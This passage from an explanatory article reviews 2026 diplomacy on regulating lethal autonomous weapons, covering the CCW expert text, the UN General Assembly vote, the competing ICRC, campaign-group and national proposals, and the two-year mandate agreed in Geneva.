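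The judges were deciding what a defence secretary may do to a supplier that says no. Neither court ruled on whether AI is reliable enough to control a weapon. But if the ruling stands, a company that wants Pentagon contracts has a strong reason to sell models that refuse as little as possible.

### From the expert text to the UN vote

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that an expert group of nearly 130 countries agreed a text defining lethal autonomous weapons on 5 September 2026. The text contains elements of possible rules. The experts left open whether those rules would be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate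 ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

A shared definition is a modest but real achievement, because governments had often said they opposed killer robots while meaning quite different weapons. The German coalition, for example, rejected only those completely beyond human control.

The text was a first step, and states then argued about what should come next. In early September, Brazil, on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria, on behalf of the African countries, had called for binding rules. In early October, the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaign groups wanted an agreement within one year.

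On 29 October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

The resolution passed by a very large majority, but UN resolutions of this kind are not binding, and several of the countries whose decisions matter most voted against it or abstained. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that North Korea boasted of a new torpedo system with AI a few days before the next round of talks.

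### What each proposal would regulate

The proposals differ in what they would make illegal. A rule can require a human to control the weapon, ban its use against certain kinds of target, or ban weapons whose effects the user cannot predict.

| Who | What the proposal regulates | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Predictability and target type, with restrictions on other autonomous weapons | Binding |
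| Stop Killer Robots | Human control and target type, with restrictions on other autonomous weapons | Binding |
| France and 49 other states | Human control | Their October statement stressed urgency |
| United States | At home, human judgment and predictability | Non-binding |
| China | Mainly human control, in a very narrow class of weapons | Binding "when conditions have matured" |
| Russia | No new limits; it considers existing law sufficient | Opposes binding rules |

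The ICRC would ban "unpredictable" autonomous weapons, whose effects people cannot adequately foresee or control, and autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. The ban on unpredictable weapons addresses the most serious form of the responsibility gap, in which nobody knows how often a weapon errs. But predictable weapons can also do terrible things. That ban would not cover a drone that reliably hits whatever market its owner chooses, so the ordinary law of war has to forbid the attack.

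A ban on weapons that target people would be fairly clear. A machine would never have to decide whether a man with a rifle is surrendering. Investigators who recovered a drone's software could also look for "person" in its list of targets, which is easier than proving what an operator was doing at the time. But people are often inside or beside the objects that weapons attack. A weapon that targets vehicles could still kill a family in a truck at a checkpoint, and a drone that targets propane tanks, as the one that struck Zaporizhzhia apparently did, does not target people at all. The ICRC would cover such weapons with restrictions, so the protection of people near these targets would depend heavily on how strict those restrictions are.

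Stop Killer Robots also has a two-part policy, which would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. Its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the vote alongside the group's call for new international law "to ensure human control over force". A requirement for human control would exclude many weapons that the other two kinds of rule might allow, such as a predictable drone that attacks tanks by itself. It is also the hardest requirement to verify, because a strike does the same damage whether the pilot considered it for 20 seconds or an hour. Most of the drone attacks on Sudan's markets would apparently have satisfied a rule that required only human control.

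Abroad, as in its directive at home, the United States accepts that commanders should exercise judgment and that testers should check how weapons behave, but it does not want a treaty to make those policies binding. A government that intends to follow such rules anyway would lose little by signing a treaty that required them, provided that its enemies also signed and complied, but American officials have some reason to doubt that Russia would.

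China's position is more ambiguous, and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this deliberate. China says it supports a binding instrument when conditions have matured, but does not say when that will be. In a 2022 working paper, it described the weapons it considers unacceptable as lethal, free of human control for their whole task, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all of these characteristics to count as unacceptable, a ban would not constrain China, because hardly any army would want such a weapon and adding an off switch would be enough to exempt it.

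All these proposals concern machines that attack without enough human involvement. As far as their published outlines show, none would require a machine to refuse an unlawful order from the human who controls it.

### Two more years

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked it to move towards binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". He had wanted states to finish negotiating them by the end of 2026.

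Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the dispute forced organisers to cancel some formal meetings. Excélsior had reported before the conference that Russia wanted to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. Negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning on 21 November, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

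The countries in the treaty talks gave the expert group two years, rather than the five the United States had proposed, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, so the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. It is much weaker than the majority wanted. A diplomat from a country that supports new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

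Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that the path to a binding instrument "is still open". News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded states that 163 of them had just asked for negotiations. Both reactions are fair, because the group's task is now, for the first time, to write an instrument rather than discuss its elements, but the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can still block the result.

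Consensus has sometimes produced a ban, as in 1995, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to prohibit blinding lasers, which armies had barely begun to develop and could easily do without. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because the states that would have to give them up are already buying the components and testing them in war.

Some observers and former officers therefore want states to consider negotiating outside the convention. Governments dissatisfied with slow or weak results under the convention have done this before, agreeing separate treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter than anything Russia would accept in Geneva. It might make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use,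 but it would not bind the armies that are furthest ahead with them.
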